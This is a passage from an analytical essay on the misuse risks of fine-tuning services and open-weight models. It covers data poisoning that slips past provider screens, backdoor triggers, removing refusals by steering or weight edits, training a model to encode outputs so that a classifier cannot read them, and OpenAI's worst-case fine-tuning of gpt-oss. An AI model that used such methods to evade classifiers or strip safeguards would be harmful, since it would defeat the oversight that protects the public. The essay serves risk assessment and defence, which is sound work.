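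Screening the training data should work well against careless attackers. If 100 of 5,000 examples are harmful and the screen recognises half of them, the provider will find about 50 and can refuse the whole job. An attacker has to disguise nearly every harmful example. Hossain and colleagues point to research in which specially written data made models harmful without setting off a provider's data checks. Some of this data taught a hidden behaviour, and some mixed a little harmful data with a lot of harmless data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the reliable detection of disguised data as an open problem. A screen that judges each example separately can miss harmful behaviour that many innocent-looking examples teach together.

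Testing the trained model can catch damage that a data screen would miss, including unintended damage. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues found that even training on harmless data weakened refusals. After this training, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 out of 1. They searched for the most harmful training settings, so an ordinary customer would usually do less damage. A provider could detect the change by sending harmful requests to both the trained model and the base model and comparing their refusals.

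The provider should include text attacks as well as plain requests in this comparison, because an adapter, like the steering vectors that Li and colleagues tested, might mainly lower a model's resistance to text attacks.

Tests are much less likely to find a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion possible two-token triggers, so a tester who tried a million at random would have a one in 10,000 chance of finding the right one. The backdoor attack in TamperBench reached an average harmfulness score of 0.79, but Hossain and colleagues used only harmful training data, which a provider would probably notice. The score therefore shows what the attack can do to a downloaded model, but not whether it would get past a provider's screening.

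When the customer uses the trigger, the request and the answer still pass through the provider's servers, so an output classifier may catch what the earlier tests missed, unless the training also taught the model to write in a code that the classifier can't read. The provider can also delete the adapter, which it couldn't do if someone had trained the adapter on a downloaded model.

### Downloadable models

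A developer gives up much of its control over a model by publishing the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to its previous version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two releases.

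Tse and colleagues recommend publishing classifiers with the weights, even though users can leave them out, because the classifiers prevent accidents, deter unskilled attackers and give companies that build on the model a starting point for their own safeguards.

Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups. Ordinary users run the model as it is and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can train adapters or edit the model on a single machine. Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model, and well-resourced actors have data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. Attackers in one group can help those in another. For example, a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight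 text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Researchers can sometimes trace such copies by using the weights to infer which model they came from, or by checking for a watermark that the developer hid in the weights. A site such as Hugging Face can then remove a harmful copy. These methods don't work against attacks that leave the weights unchanged, because there is no altered copy to find. A jailbreak prompt can spread as a few lines of text. A steering vector for one layer of gpt-oss-120b has 2,880 entries and takes up less than six kilobytes in a 16-bit format.

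Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models to learn what people may be doing with downloaded ones. A company that hosts its own open-weight model could discover a new jailbreak this way, but could block it only on its own servers. It could also publish corrected weights, but an attacker would have no reason to use them.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Because a developer can do so little after publishing weights, it needs to estimate the possible harm beforehand. Many developers have reported how often the released model refuses unsafe requests, but this reveals little about what an attacker could do after changing the model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI instead trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

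"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't have built it from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Rewarding the model for answering unsafe requests reduced its refusals to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general science questions.

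For biology, the model was also trained on specialist data and on searching the web. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model outscored human experts, who got about 20 per cent. But the modified model did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3. The modified gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of their four biology tests and worse on the others. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models did about equally well on average. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its label for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory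 Group concluded that the modified gpt-oss didn't reach High either, whether in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

Training helped less with cybersecurity. After practising on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, the model improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals made no difference. Repeated attempts, which need no change to the weights, could help more. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model could solve 75 per cent of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk detection when attacking a live system.

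The results may still understate the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data, gave the model only basic tools and didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. However, their comparison with other open-weight models may overstate how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but they hadn't given the other models the same extra training.

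The tests also raise doubts about this use of data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the success of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* and suggest that the details of the filtering matter a great deal.

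When they reviewed the field, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

### Whether fine-tuning is the worst case

Tse and colleagues think developers must run worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning before releasing a model's weights. They also want developers to test steering, direct edits to the model, pruning (removing some of the weights), quantisation, backdoors, merging with other models, and distillation (training another model on its outputs). These additional tests would be unnecessary if fine-tuning always showed the worst case.

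There is a reasonable argument that it should. Let $H$ measure how harmful a model's answers are, and suppose that for every intervention $z$, such as a prompt or a steering vector, some set of weights would make the model give the same answers without $z$. Then

$$\max_{\theta'} H(\theta') \;\ge\; \max_z H(\theta, z).$$

The left side, however, is the maximum over all possible weights, and no tester can compute it. Fine-tuning finds only one set of weights, $\hat\theta$, and $H(\hat\theta)$ may be lower than what a steering vector achieves. A successful attack proves only that the worst case is at least that bad. Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds on a model's worst behaviour, but only a very thorough search would justify treating the result as an upper bound.

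Fine-tuning can fall far short of the most effective change to a model's weights. On Kuo and colleagues' undefended Llama model, removing a refusal direction succeeded 99 per cent of the time and fine-tuning about 77 per cent. They removed the direction by editing the weights, so there were more effective weights that fine-tuning had not reached. Results also vary between versions of fine-tuning. The most effective attack in TamperBench came first on only 14 of the 21 models, so a developer who used that attack alone would have missed the worst result on the other seven.

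A defence against fine-tuning, such as SEAM, can widen the gap, so a developer who tested the defended model only with fine-tuning could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

Testing a model by fine-tuning it can also miss what an attacker could gain by adding documents to the prompt. Casper and colleagues report that a model trained on filtered data, which knew little about biological threats, could still answer questions about them when the prompt contained the relevant text. Wallace and colleagues partly avoided this problem by letting gpt-oss search the web.

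How much testing a developer needs depends on what it wants to know. To estimate what a model could contribute to an attack once its refusals are gone, the developer can reasonably fine-tune the model carefully and give it documents and tools. After the training by Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss refused almost nothing, so a prefilled answer or a steering vector would have had few refusals left to overcome. But to find out whether a safeguard works, the developer has to test it separately against fine-tuning, steering, prefilling and text attacks, because a safeguard that stops one of these may not stop another.

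The worst case also doesn't show how many people could cause harm. Few attackers can afford a seven-figure training run, but anyone can copy a published prompt. Removing refusals costs much less than adding new abilities. Casper and colleagues point out that even if a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, an attacker may be able to run that many in minutes for tens of dollars.

Testing a fine-tuned copy of a hosted model is a poor substitute for attacking the service, because the result doesn't depend on whether the provider uses classifiers or how well they work.

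### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models have benefits that hosted models can't fully match. People can use them for data that must not leave a hospital or company, or in places without a reliable internet connection. They can adapt them to languages that large developers neglect, and outside researchers can check a developer's claims. Much of the research on steering and refusal directions required access to weights. Security teams can also use a downloaded model to find flaws in their own software without relying on a provider, an advantage that became clear when Fable 5's users lost access overnight.

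One reply is that developers can provide some of these benefits without giving everyone the weights. They can let vetted researchers study a model under controlled conditions, or release it in stages. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Because of the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access through its servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staged release gives the developer time to find problems, but publishing the weights is still irreversible. If the developer never publishes them, users still depend on the developer and have to send it their data.

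Casper and colleagues suggest that a customisation service could also be one of these stages. The developer would let customers train the model fairly freely and watch how they misuse it. Casper and colleagues argue that attackers would have little reason to disguise their training data if the developer didn't restrict it. However, an attacker who expected the weights to become public could wait until then.

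Another intermediate option is to run some layers of a model on the user's computer and the rest on the provider's servers. The provider can then refuse to run its part, but the user could presumably still steer the layers on their own machine. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model, but Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet understands well how much harder this becomes for large models.

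Supporters of open release also appeal to marginal risk, the harm that a new model adds to what people can already do. If attackers can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding the new one achieves little. Wallace and colleagues used this argument for gpt-oss, but they warn, as do Tse and colleagues, that small increases add up. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some test, the best open-weight model scores 40, and each new release adds 3 points. The seventh release would be dangerous, even though it was only slightly more capable than the sixth.

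Tse and colleagues therefore set lower limits on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They consider where people will be able to run the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could get from its weights and how well society could cope. Under their framework, a developer should publish the full weights only if the risk would be broadly acceptable even with the safeguards removed. The developer should restrict or stage the release if the risk is tolerable only with further protections, and suspend it if the model crosses a "red line". This is a sensible way to account for the loss of control, but the decision depends on overall judgement, so a developer that wants to publish has a lot of freedom to justify doing so.

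The framework also recommends lighter checks for models well below the best hosted ones, which becomes less reassuring as the best models improve. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are rated High for biology and chemistry and Critical, the top level, for cybersecurity. A model could be well below these two and still be more dangerous than o3, the standard OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best hosted ones.

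Wallace and colleagues expected in 2025 that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High. They wrote that, to keep releasing weights safely, developers would probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks, and society would need better protection against biological and other threats. They gave TAR as an example of such a method, but it has since failed to withstand determined fine-tuning in TamperBench.
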